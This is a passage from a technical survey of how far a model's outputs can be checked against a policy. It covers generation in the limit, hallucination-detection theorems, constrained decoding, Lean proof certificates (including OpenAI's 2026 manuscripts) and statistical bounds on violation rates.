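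In another case from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, no one can ever prove from the examples that an unrevealed number is approved. Each candidate set is an evenly spaced sequence of integers, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, plus any finite set of extra integers. The examples so far could all be extras, so every unrevealed number is missing from some candidate consistent with them. A sound filter would therefore have to block every number that the adversary had not yet revealed. A learner can still generate in the limit by taking the two largest examples, $i < j$, and printing $j + (j - i)$. Some time after the last extra has appeared, the two largest examples both belong to the sequence, and so does every number printed from then on.

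### Detecting violations from approved examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adds the model being checked to the game. The adversary also picks the set $G$ of strings that the model can produce. After each example, a detector reports either that all of $G$ is approved or that the model violates the policy. The detector can check whether any given string is in $G$, and it succeeds in the limit if its reports are correct from some step on. This is the inclusion question, whether $G$ lies within the approved set, for an overseer who has to learn that set from examples.

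For the integer list, suppose the model can print every nonzero integer and the detector knows this. The model complies only if the approved set is $N_\infty$. The adversary can defeat any detector in this case.

1. Reveal 1, and then $-1, -2, -3$ and so on. These examples fit $N_1$, under which the model violates the policy because it can print 2. A successful detector must therefore report a violation at some point.
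2. When it does, reveal 2 and continue with the negative numbers. The examples now fit $N_2$, so the detector must report a violation again.
3. Each time it does, reveal the next positive number and continue as before.

If at some stage the detector never reports another violation, the adversary keeps listing negative numbers forever. The approved set is then one of the $N_n$, and the detector wrongly reports compliance from then on. If the detector keeps reporting violations, the adversary eventually reveals every nonzero integer. The approved set is then $N_\infty$, so the model complies and the detector has been wrong infinitely often. Although printing approved numbers is trivial, a detector that sees only approved numbers cannot settle whether the model complies, even if it knows the model completely.

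Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting violations from approved examples is possible exactly when identifying the approved set from those examples is. To show that identification makes detection possible, they use a detector that runs an identification algorithm and treats its current guess as the approved set. The detector looks for a string that the model can produce but that is outside the guess, checking one more string at each step. Once the guess is correct, the detector finds any violation after finitely many steps.

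Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify the approved set. At step $t$, the learner has the detector check each of the first $t$ candidates that is consistent with the examples so far, treating the candidate as a model's output set. It then guesses the first candidate that passes. Among the candidates listed before the approved set, the examples eventually rule out any that lacks an approved string, and the detector eventually rules out any that contains a forbidden one.

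Karbasi and colleagues' theorem is correct, but their example of an impossible case is wrong. In the example, each candidate set contains the multiples of one whole number, so the approved set can be identified by the greatest common divisor of its members.

### What forbidden examples add

In a second version of the game, the adversary lists every string, approved or forbidden, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection in the limit is then possible for every countable list of candidates. The detector reports compliance until it sees a string labeled "forbidden" that the model can produce, and reports a violation from then on. If the approved set is $N_5$, the label on 6 or any larger number is enough to show that the model that prints every nonzero integer is in violation.

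This procedure doesn't use the list of candidates, so it works even if the overseer has no idea what the policy might be. The overseer also doesn't need to be able to decide which strings the model can produce, because a list of the model's outputs is enough.

However, as with a policy that is known in advance, the search can confirm only violations, so a report of compliance is never final.

Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. It shows that forbidden examples can provide information that no number of approved examples can. But the proof assumes a correct label for every string, whereas people who train a grader have labels for only a tiny share of possible outputs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many forbidden examples a detector needs and whether it can still work when some labels are wrong.

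### Validity against breadth

A learner that prints only approved negative numbers makes no errors, but it never prints the approved positive ones. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a model can avoid all forbidden strings and still be able to produce every unseen approved one. They assumed the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives positive probability to every approved string and to no others. They proved that for most lists of candidate sets, and for a large class of models that includes next-token predictors, no training method achieves both aims as the number of examples grows. If the learner also sees examples of forbidden strings, both aims are achievable for every countable list.

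The integer list shows the source of the conflict. While the examples fit $N_1$, a learner that aims at exactly the approved set must eventually exclude 2 from its possible outputs. The adversary then reveals 2, and the learner must eventually exclude 3, and so on. If the approved set is $N_\infty$, the learner keeps excluding approved numbers.

Partial breadth is possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have found an algorithm that, for every countable list, makes only finitely many errors and eventually prints at least half of the approved set. More precisely, among the first $n$ approved strings in a fixed order, the share that the algorithm ever prints does not stay below one half by any fixed margin as $n$ grows. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat examples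 and the adversary may reveal the other half first.

Some recent work permits errors that never stop but become rarer. If a learner errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it makes 19 errors in its first million outputs, and its error rate tends to zero. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, proved that allowing such errors can let a learner cover more of the approved set when the adversary withholds much of it. If the adversary reveals almost none of the set, their algorithm still covers nearly all of it, while the best previous guarantee for learners that eventually stop making errors falls to almost nothing. An overseer who needs every output to be approved could not use a learner that keeps making errors.

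Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that every error rate above zero, up to and including 100 per cent, is the lowest that generation can achieve for some collection of candidates. These collections are all uncountable, because every countable collection allows generation with finitely many errors. Policies that can be written as finite texts form a countable collection, so the result has little relevance to them.

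A safety policy may also forbid some correct strings. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) describes work by Anastasopoulos and others on "safe language generation", in which the learner must produce members of the target set while avoiding a harmful subset. In that problem, showing that a string belongs to the target set does not show that it is safe to print.

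### How many examples and how many mistakes

For a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number of examples that is always enough. Let $m$ be the largest number of members shared by any group of candidates that share only finitely many. After $m+1$ different examples, the candidates consistent with them share more than $m$ members, so they must share infinitely many. The learner can then print any shared member that has not appeared as an example and prove that it is approved.

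A learner can see an enormous number of examples before it has any evidence about which set is the approved one. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a later paper with the same main title, construct two simple sets over an alphabet of $n$ numbered symbols. Strings in the first set contain each odd-numbered symbol at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second set reverses these conditions. The two sets share the $n!$ strings that contain every symbol exactly once, and the adversary can reveal all of these first. With 20 symbols, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them.

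For regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow doubly exponentially with the number of candidates. For context-free languages, which can include rules about nested brackets, Arenas and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient number, even for two infinite sets. Their proof turns any Turing machine into two grammars. If the machine halts after $t$ steps, the grammars have exactly $2^t$ strings in common, each a complete record of the run. A computable bound on the number of examples would therefore give a computable limit on how long a halting machine can run, which would solve the halting problem. These results concern the number of examples a learner needs, not the time it takes to process them.

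A learner can take a long time to reach its last mistake and still make few mistakes. In the example with 20 symbols, the learner can print unrevealed strings that belong to both sets until none are left. It then has to guess, and at worst it makes one mistake before an example rules out the wrong set. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that for any finite list of $N$ candidates, a learner can limit itself to $\log_2 N$ mistakes, rounded down, without delaying the last mistake. With a thousand candidates, the limit is nine mistakes. For an infinite list, a learner can limit its mistakes to roughly the logarithm of the approved set's position on the list, but it then loses the best known guarantees on when the last mistake occurs.

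The last mistake can still come extremely late. In the example with 20 symbols, the learner could produce only approved outputs for longer than any overseer could keep watching, and then produce a forbidden one.

### Unlimited time and worst-case order

A guarantee in the limit does not specify a time after which all outputs will be correct. That time may depend on both the approved set and the order of the examples (*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, 2026), neither of which an overseer knows in advance.

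With unlimited time, even some useless methods count as successes. If a length limit makes the approved set finite, a detector can report a violation as long as the model can produce any string that has not appeared among the examples. Its reports are correct once the adversary has revealed every approved string, which could take up to $10^{500}$ examples for replies of 100 tokens.

Worst-case order makes the game harder than many real problems. The adversary in the integer example can hold back 6 for as long as it likes, so the absence of 6 is never evidence that 6 is forbidden. Random examples do not remove this difficulty if their distribution can be anything, and Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to that case. But suppose the examples are independent and the overseer knows that 6, if approved, has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn each time. The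 chance that an approved 6 is missing from 7,000 examples is then below 0.1 per cent, so if 6 is missing, the overseer can conclude with some confidence that it is forbidden without having seen any forbidden examples.

### A bound for models that imitate their training text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound relating the rate at which a base model produces errors to how well the model's probabilities separate valid strings from errors. A base model is a language model trained only to imitate a large body of text. The bound involves neither a limit nor an adversary.

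In the version without prompts, a finite set of plausible strings is divided into valid strings $V$ and errors $E$. The training text is a sample from a distribution $p$ that gives probability only to valid strings. The model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it outputs an error.

The classification test uses a mixture of strings. Half come from $p$ and are therefore valid, and half are uniformly random members of $E$. A string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") be the probability that this rule misclassifies a test string. Then

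$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $A$ is the set of strings that the rule accepts as valid.

Half the test strings are valid and half are errors, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equals the probability under $p$ that the rule rejects a string, plus the fraction of $E$ that it accepts.

- Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the share of $E$ that the rule accepts is at most the model's probability of printing an accepted error.
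- The rejected strings have at most $\delta$ more probability under $p$ than under the model. Under the model, their probability is that of the rejected errors plus at most $|V|/|E|$ for the rejected valid strings, since each of these has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

Adding these gives the bound $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \leq \text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$. With prompts, $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt.

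If the rule misclassifies 10 per cent of the test strings, errors outnumber valid strings by a hundred to one, and $\delta$ is 0.02, then at least 17 per cent of the model's outputs are errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is normally small for base models. If it were large, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted strings would make the model fit the training text better, and training would tend to make that change.

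The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It generalises an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts a correction, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, which shrinks slowly as the number $N$ of training examples grows. It therefore guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent minus $\delta$ for a million examples, and about 18 per cent minus $\delta$ for a hundred million.

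Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid outputs as harder than classifying them, but in the integer example generating is trivial and checking is impossible. The results are compatible because the two kinds of generator must meet different requirements. A learner in the game may keep to a safe part of the approved set, while a base model has to reproduce the whole distribution of its training text. A model that always prints "I don't know" makes no errors if that reply counts as valid, but if the reply makes up 1 per cent of the training text, $\delta$ is 0.99 and the bound is vacuous. Further training can also move a model away from the distribution of its training text, so the bound does not show that errors are inevitable in the models people use. The converse of the bound does not hold either, since a model may produce many errors even if its probabilities separate valid strings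 from errors well.

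## Restricting generation and attaching proofs

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty of checking a model's outputs by building compliance into how the model produces them. One method sets the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero while the model writes. Another requires the model to attach a proof to each output, and a short program then checks the proof. With either method, the developer only has to prove properties of a short program around the model and can ignore the model's billions of parameters.

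### Masking tokens

Suppose the railway company uses a model to read customers' letters and record each travel date in the format 2026-03-14. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise this format by checking for four digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and two more digits. With more states, it can also reject month 13 and 30 February.

Grammar-constrained decoding runs such a machine alongside the model. Before each new token, the software must:

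1. Record the machine's state after the text so far.
2. Find every token after which the text could still grow into an approved string. The end token qualifies only if the text is already an approved string.
3. Mask all other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. Renormalise, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and then pick a token at random with these probabilities.

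If the output so far is 2026-02-, for example, the next character can only be 0, 1 or 2, because no day in February starts with 3. A token can contain several characters, such as 2026 or -0, so the software has to run the machine through each character in the token.

For formats with nested parts, a parser replaces the machine. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which reads the grammar and the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next. The method works with any language model, but the user must be able to see and change the probabilities at every step. OpenAI did not give its customers that access at the time. Developers who run their own models can now use masking tools built into widely used software.

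At every step, the text so far can still be extended to an approved string, and the model can end only on an approved one. Every reply that reaches the end token is therefore approved, whatever the prompt or seed. This guarantee requires no analysis of what the model has learned.

The guarantee fails if something other than the end token stops the model. With a limit of eight characters, the reply might be 2026-03-, which is not a date. The developer can prevent this by changing step 2 so that a token qualifies only if the output can still be completed as an approved string within the limit. For a machine with finitely many states, a program can compute the shortest ending from each state in advance. Generation can also fail if the software keeps only the 50 most probable tokens before applying the mask. If the model was about to write "March", those 50 may include no digit, leaving no token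 to choose.

Step 2 also restricts which policies a mask can enforce. An algorithm can carry it out for regular languages and context-free grammars, but not for every decidable set. Suppose an approved string consists of a program $e$, a colon and a row of $t$ dots, where $e$ halts on its own text within $t$ steps. A filter can check a finished string by running $e$ for $t$ steps. A mask has to determine, as soon as the colon appears, whether $e$ ever halts on its own text, which is a form of the halting problem and therefore undecidable.

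Type rules for code are a practical example of a policy that goes beyond grammar. Many programming languages assign a type, such as number or text, to each value and reject programs that use a value of the wrong type. A type-constrained decoder has to determine whether an unfinished program can still be completed without a type error. A program that passes this check can still do harm, for example by deleting a database. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes ChopChop, a general framework for constraints on meaning as well as syntax, and investigates when constraints help. When the constraint fits the intended programming language, a small model, Gemma-2-2B, benefits more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. One likely reason is that larger models make fewer of the errors the constraint prevents.

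### How masking changes the probabilities

A mask blocks forbidden strings, but it can also change which approved strings the model is most likely to produce. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 0 with probability 0.9. The second is 1 with probability 0.01 after a 0 and 0.5 after a 1. The policy allows only 01 and 11.

Without a mask, the model writes 01 with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and 11 with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Among its approved outputs, the share of 01 is

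$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.05} \approx 0.15.$$

The mask allows both first tokens because each can lead to an approved string. The model therefore still starts with 0 nine times out of ten, and the mask then forces the second token to be 1, so 01 is generated with probability 0.90. The model gave 01 a low probability because 1 rarely follows 0, and renormalising at the second step removes that information.

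*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct formula. For an unfinished text $y$, let $h(y)$ be the probability that the model, writing without a mask, would complete it to an approved string. The next token $v$ should then have the probability

$$p(v \mid y) \cdot \frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}.$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.01 after a 0, 0.5 after a 1, and 0.059 at the start, so the first token should be 0 with probability $0.9 \times 0.01/0.059 \approx 0.15$. For real models, nobody can compute $h$ exactly, because it is a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

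Another way to get the right proportions is to let the model write without a mask, discard forbidden outputs and try again. Here only one output in 17 is approved, so this takes 17 attempts on average, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees an approved output.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate $h$ with a small program called SHIM. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 texts from the model without a mask and record which of them the parser accepts. They train SHIM to predict acceptance from the parser's state, the characters of any unfinished word, and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by its estimate. The mask still sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, so a bad estimate can distort the probabilities of allowed tokens but cannot cause the model to output a forbidden string.

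Özgü and colleagues compared SHIM with ordinary masking and with ASAp, a 2024 method that uses dead ends found during generation to adjust later attempts. They tested the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas and on four database queries. They measured distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. In the example with 01 and 11, masking gives a divergence of about 1.54, using natural logarithms. The second column averages the results for the 14 formula grammars.

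| Method | Mean divergence | Seconds per formula | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 | 3.86 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 | 80.44 |
| SHIM (logistic regression) | 0.038 | 2.52 | 4.78 |
| SHIM (small neural network) | 0.035 | 3.64 | 4.54 |

The simpler version of SHIM was faster than plain masking on formulas, probably because a mask alone can lead the model into long, forced endings. ASAp did poorly partly because Özgü and colleagues capped it at 100 samples per grammar, since more would have taken too long. On the full database grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output. The database queries are weak evidence because there were only four, and plain masking had the lowest divergence on one of them.

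Matching the model's own distribution is worthwhile only if that distribution favors good outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) therefore trains the model with the mask on instead, rewarding complete outputs so that the model can adapt to the constraint.

Masks can also make answers less accurate. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found a significant loss of accuracy when a grammar's symbols do not line up with the model's tokens. For instance, a badly designed mask might make a model write 2026 as four separate digits when it would normally write it as one token. The paper's own method, DOMINO, enforces the grammar with as few changes as possible and adds little or no running time.

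None of these corrections helps if the right answer is missing from the approved set. For example, a customer's letter may not mention a date, but a model that can write only dates will still supply one. The company can fix this by adding "none" to the approved set.

### Proofs that a program can check

A mask cannot enforce a policy that approves exactly the provable statements of arithmetic, because no algorithm can always determine whether the model has written a provable statement and may stop. But if the model must supply a proof with each statement, a filter can check the proofs and block any statement whose proof fails.

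The proof is an example of a certificate, which is extra material that lets an algorithm check that an output belongs to the set. A set has certificates for all its members, and for no other strings, if and only if it is enumerable. If an algorithm lists the set, the number of the line on which a string appears can serve as its certificate, because the overseer can read the list up to that line. Conversely, if a checking algorithm exists, we can list the set by going through all pairs of a string and a possible certificate and writing down each string whose certificate passes. The true statements of arithmetic and the harmless programs are not enumerable, so neither set has such a system of certificates.

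Certificates can be extremely long. If the set is undecidable, any computable limit on certificate length is too short for some members, just as any computable deadline for reading a list is too early for some members.

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997 as a way to run programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it follows the policy. The recipient's computer uses the program and the policy to derive a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. It then checks that the attached proof proves this statement, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program is also safe.

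With proof-carrying code, the recipient's computer derives the statement that the supplier must prove, so the supplier cannot get a dangerous program accepted by proving something irrelevant. Mathematical proofs written by AI models often lack this protection, because the model may write both the formal statement and its proof.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

People and models can use the Lean language to write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, each with a formal proof that anyone can recheck by machine. On 6 October OpenAI made a much larger release, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722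 manuscripts* (2026) reports that this release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

Most of these results had no certificate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof of the intended statement would have exposed the mistake, since a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

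The company also revised fourteen manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one that had been verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but worries about those without a Lean proof.

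Finding proofs is also much harder than checking them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. A system that could publish only certified answers would have returned no answer to most of those problems.

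### What a proof checker leaves open

The most important gap is between the formal statement and the statement someone meant to prove. Suppose a model tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, but its formal definition of a prime number accidentally includes every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but it does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Only someone who understands the conjecture and reads the definitions can notice the difference.

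gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that people who are new to Lean may trust an AI-produced proof just because it compiles. A Lean file can add its own axioms, for example, or mark a missing step with a placeholder that causes only a warning. The blog recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate place and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to compare the finished proofs with them. A mathematician can then concentrate on the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. The definitions they use still need the same attention.

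The checker is also a program and may have bugs. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof reduces the chance that a bug goes unnoticed. Lean's website lists a public benchmark for such checkers, Lean Kernel Arena, among the events of 2026.

A correct proof of the right statement may still be neither new nor important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. If a policy requires research to be correct, original and properly credited, a Lean proof verifies only the correctness.

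### A judge with an approved fallback

If a policy has neither a grammar nor a system of proofs, a developer can still guarantee that a system's outputs pass a particular test. Melo and colleagues propose a judge, an algorithm $J$ that reads a prompt $u$ and an output $w$ and either approves or rejects the output. For every prompt there must be some fallback output $d(u)$ that the judge approves. The complete system $S$ then runs a model $M$ and returns

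$$S(u) = \begin{cases} M(u) & \text{if } J \text{ approves } M(u) \text{ for } u,\\ d(u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The judge approves the result in both cases, so the output complies whatever the model does. The simplest fallback is a fixed sentence such as "I cannot answer that." If the judge rejects this sentence for some prompts, the software can try all strings in order until the judge approves one.

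Both the model and the judge must always stop, because the judge needs a finished output to check, and the user gets neither that output nor the fallback until the judge finishes. For example, a judge that searches a list of provable statements needs a deadline, so it rejects any provable statement it doesn't reach in time.

The guarantee covers only the judge's verdicts. If the judge is a trained classifier, the developer has proved that every output passes the classifier, but any output it wrongly approves can still reach the user. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. They add that the same construction can produce a system that provably always violates a policy.

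A fallback can also make a system useless. The two-token model writes an approved string only 5.9 per cent of the time, so users would see the fallback in 94 per cent of cases. If the software tries up to 50 times before using the fallback, that figure drops to about 5 per cent, and the answers 01 and 11 keep their correct proportions. A mask would give an approved answer every time, but usually the less suitable one.

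### Approved strings that no restricted generator can produce

Any method a developer uses may exclude some approved strings. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can list the approved set, every generator that produces only approved strings misses infinitely many of them. As with true statements of arithmetic, if a generator missed only finitely many strings, an algorithm could list the whole approved set by adding those strings to a list of the generator's outputs.

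A generator can avoid this loss if the approved set is enumerable. For example, a generator that takes a number $n$ and prints the $n$-th provable statement covers all provable statements, and it can print their proofs as well. The set of harmless programs is not enumerable, so the theorem applies to any generator that writes only harmless programs.

For each such generator, we can construct a harmless program that it misses. Let $p$ be a program that searches all the generator's possible outputs for its own text, deletes the customer database if it finds it, and does nothing else. (There is a standard technique for giving a program access to its own text.) If the generator could write $p$, $p$ would eventually find itself and delete the database, so the generator would have written a harmful program. The generator therefore cannot write $p$, and $p$ searches forever without doing any harm.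 We could extend the generator to write $p$ too, but the same construction would give another harmless program that the extended generator misses.

Nobody is likely to ask a model for $p$, and the theorem does not show that a restricted generator misses anything useful. It does not apply if outputs have a maximum length, because the approved set is then finite. In practice, restrictions that someone chose cause more serious losses. Amer and colleagues argue that excluding approved outputs can create risk, because the excluded outputs may include a warning or a remedy. If the railway company's model can write only a date or "none", it cannot report that a customer's letter gives two different dates.

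## What a finite sample of outputs can show

Masks and proof checkers work only for policies that a program can apply. If a policy forbids dangerous medical advice, an overseer can instead run the model many times and have a grader (a person, a program or another model) label each output as approved or forbidden. A single forbidden output proves that the model violates the policy. If every output is approved, the model could still violate the policy, but the sample limits how high the violation rate can plausibly be.

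The calculation assumes that the prompts come from a fixed distribution, that the draws are independent, and that the grader labels the sampled outputs correctly. The railway company could draw prompts at random from last year's requests and run its assistant once on each, with a fresh seed. Each output is then forbidden with the same probability $p$, which is the violation rate for that distribution. Under these assumptions, the calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or whether the policy is decidable.

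### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a test of $n$ outputs finds no violations. If the violation rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The overseer chooses a small number $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and rejects every rate at which a clean test would have a probability below $\alpha$. The remaining rates satisfy

$$p \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$, the right-hand side is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, which is about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$) and about $4.6/n$ at 99 per cent.

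Medical researchers call the first approximation the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence about drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Drug companies use it when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect.

If 1,000 randomly sampled outputs contain no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 30,000 violations. To lower the bound to one in a million, the overseer needs about 3 million outputs with no violations. Labelling them at half a minute each would take a person 25,000 hours.

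The 95 per cent confidence level means that a model with a violation rate above 0.3 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 outputs. The probability that a model that passed has a rate below 0.3 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what share of the models tested had higher rates. For example, if every model tested has a rate of 1 per cent, no model that passes is below 0.3 per cent.

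The bound is an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero. The drug-safety guide warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But a test can also find no violations when the rate is high enough to matter. A model with a violation rate of one in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 outputs, and it would produce about 1,000 violations in 10 million uses.

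The rate is an average over prompts, so a rate of 0.3 per cent could mean that every prompt carries a small risk, or that three prompts in a thousand always cause a violation. To bound this average, the overseer needs a new prompt for each output. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts always cause a violation and the rest never do. A test with 1,000 different prompts would almost certainly find a violation. A test with 100 prompts and ten replies to each also produces 1,000 outputs, but it has a 37 per cent chance of finding no violations. If all 1,000 outputs are replies to the same prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt.

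### When the test finds violations

If $x$ of the $n$ outputs are forbidden, the overseer can use an interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the replies that a model gives to a single prompt. Let $b_k(p) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$ be the chance of exactly $k$ violations in $n$ outputs if the rate is $p$. The lower end of the interval, $p_L$, and the upper end, $p_U$, solve

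$$b_x(p_L) + b_{x+1}(p_L) + \cdots + b_n(p_L) = \alpha/2,$$

$$b_0(p_U) + b_1(p_U) + \cdots + b_x(p_U) = \alpha/2.$$

The interval runs from the violation rate at which the chance of seeing $x$ or more violations is $\alpha/2$ to the rate at which the chance of seeing $x$ or fewer is $\alpha/2$. It contains the true rate with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever that rate is and for any sample size fixed in advance.

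With 10 violations in 10,000 outputs, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.048 to 0.18 per cent. With one violation in 1,000, it runs from 0.0025 to 0.56 per cent. With no violations, the lower end is zero and the upper end is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. This is higher than $3/n$ because the interval splits the permitted error between its two ends.

An overseer who only needs an upper bound can replace $\alpha/2$ with $\alpha$ in the second equation. One violation in 1,000 outputs then gives an upper bound of 0.47 per cent on the violation rate. Lowering that bound to 0.3 per cent takes 1,580 outputs with only one violation among them.

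### Bounds that allow early stopping

The overseer has to choose between 1,000 and 1,580 outputs before the test begins. If the overseer plans to test 1,000 but adds another 580 whenever the first 1,000 contain one violation, a model with a violation rate of exactly 0.3 per cent gets two chances to pass. It has a 5.0 per cent chance of passing at 1,000 and a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing at 1,580, for a total of 7.6 per cent instead of 5. Similarly, if the overseer runs ten separate tests of 1,000 outputs and reports only a clean one, the same model has a 40 per cent chance of passing.

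Stopping at the first violation is harmless if the model fails the test at that point and gets no second attempt. For more flexible plans, statisticians use confidence sequences. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define one as a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For an ordinary upper bound $U_n$, the guarantee is that

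$$\Pr(p \leq U_n) \geq 1-\alpha \quad \text{for each } n,$$

while a confidence sequence guarantees that

$$\Pr(p \leq U_n \text{ for all } n) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The key difference, according to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), is that "for all" is now inside the probability. The overseer can therefore look at the results after every output and stop for any reason.

*A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016) describes a sequence for yes-or-no outcomes that Herbert Robbins published in 1970. After $n$ outputs with $x$ violations, it keeps every rate $p$ for which

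$$(n+1)\binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x} > \alpha.$$

We can explain this rule with a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on whether each output will be forbidden, at odds that are fair if the rate is $p$. One betting strategy turns the £1 into £1 divided by the left-hand side of the formula. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule rejects $p$ once the gambler has £20. If $p$ is the true rate, the game is fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20, and that the rule ever rejects $p$, is at most 5 per cent.

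With no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is $1-(\alpha/(n+1))^{1/n}$. After 1,000 clean outputs, this is about 1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a sample size fixed in advance. Lowering the bound to 0.3 per cent takes about 3,700 clean outputs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 20 million. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) notes that later researchers have found sharper sequences.

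In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a model should answer a question. The software generates replies one at a time, and an automatic grader labels each one valid or invalid. After each reply, the software computes the share of invalid replies and a margin of error. If the share plus the margin is within a permitted risk, the software generates one more reply and shows it to the user. If the share minus the margin exceeds the permitted risk, or if the software reaches its limit on replies, it declines to answer. The upper bound (the share plus the margin) applies to a single question and to replies that the model generates independently.

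Mohandas tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a permitted risk of 40 per cent and at most 40 replies per question. The software accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones, and none of the hard ones, some of which were about future events. It took 9.3 replies on average to accept an easy question.

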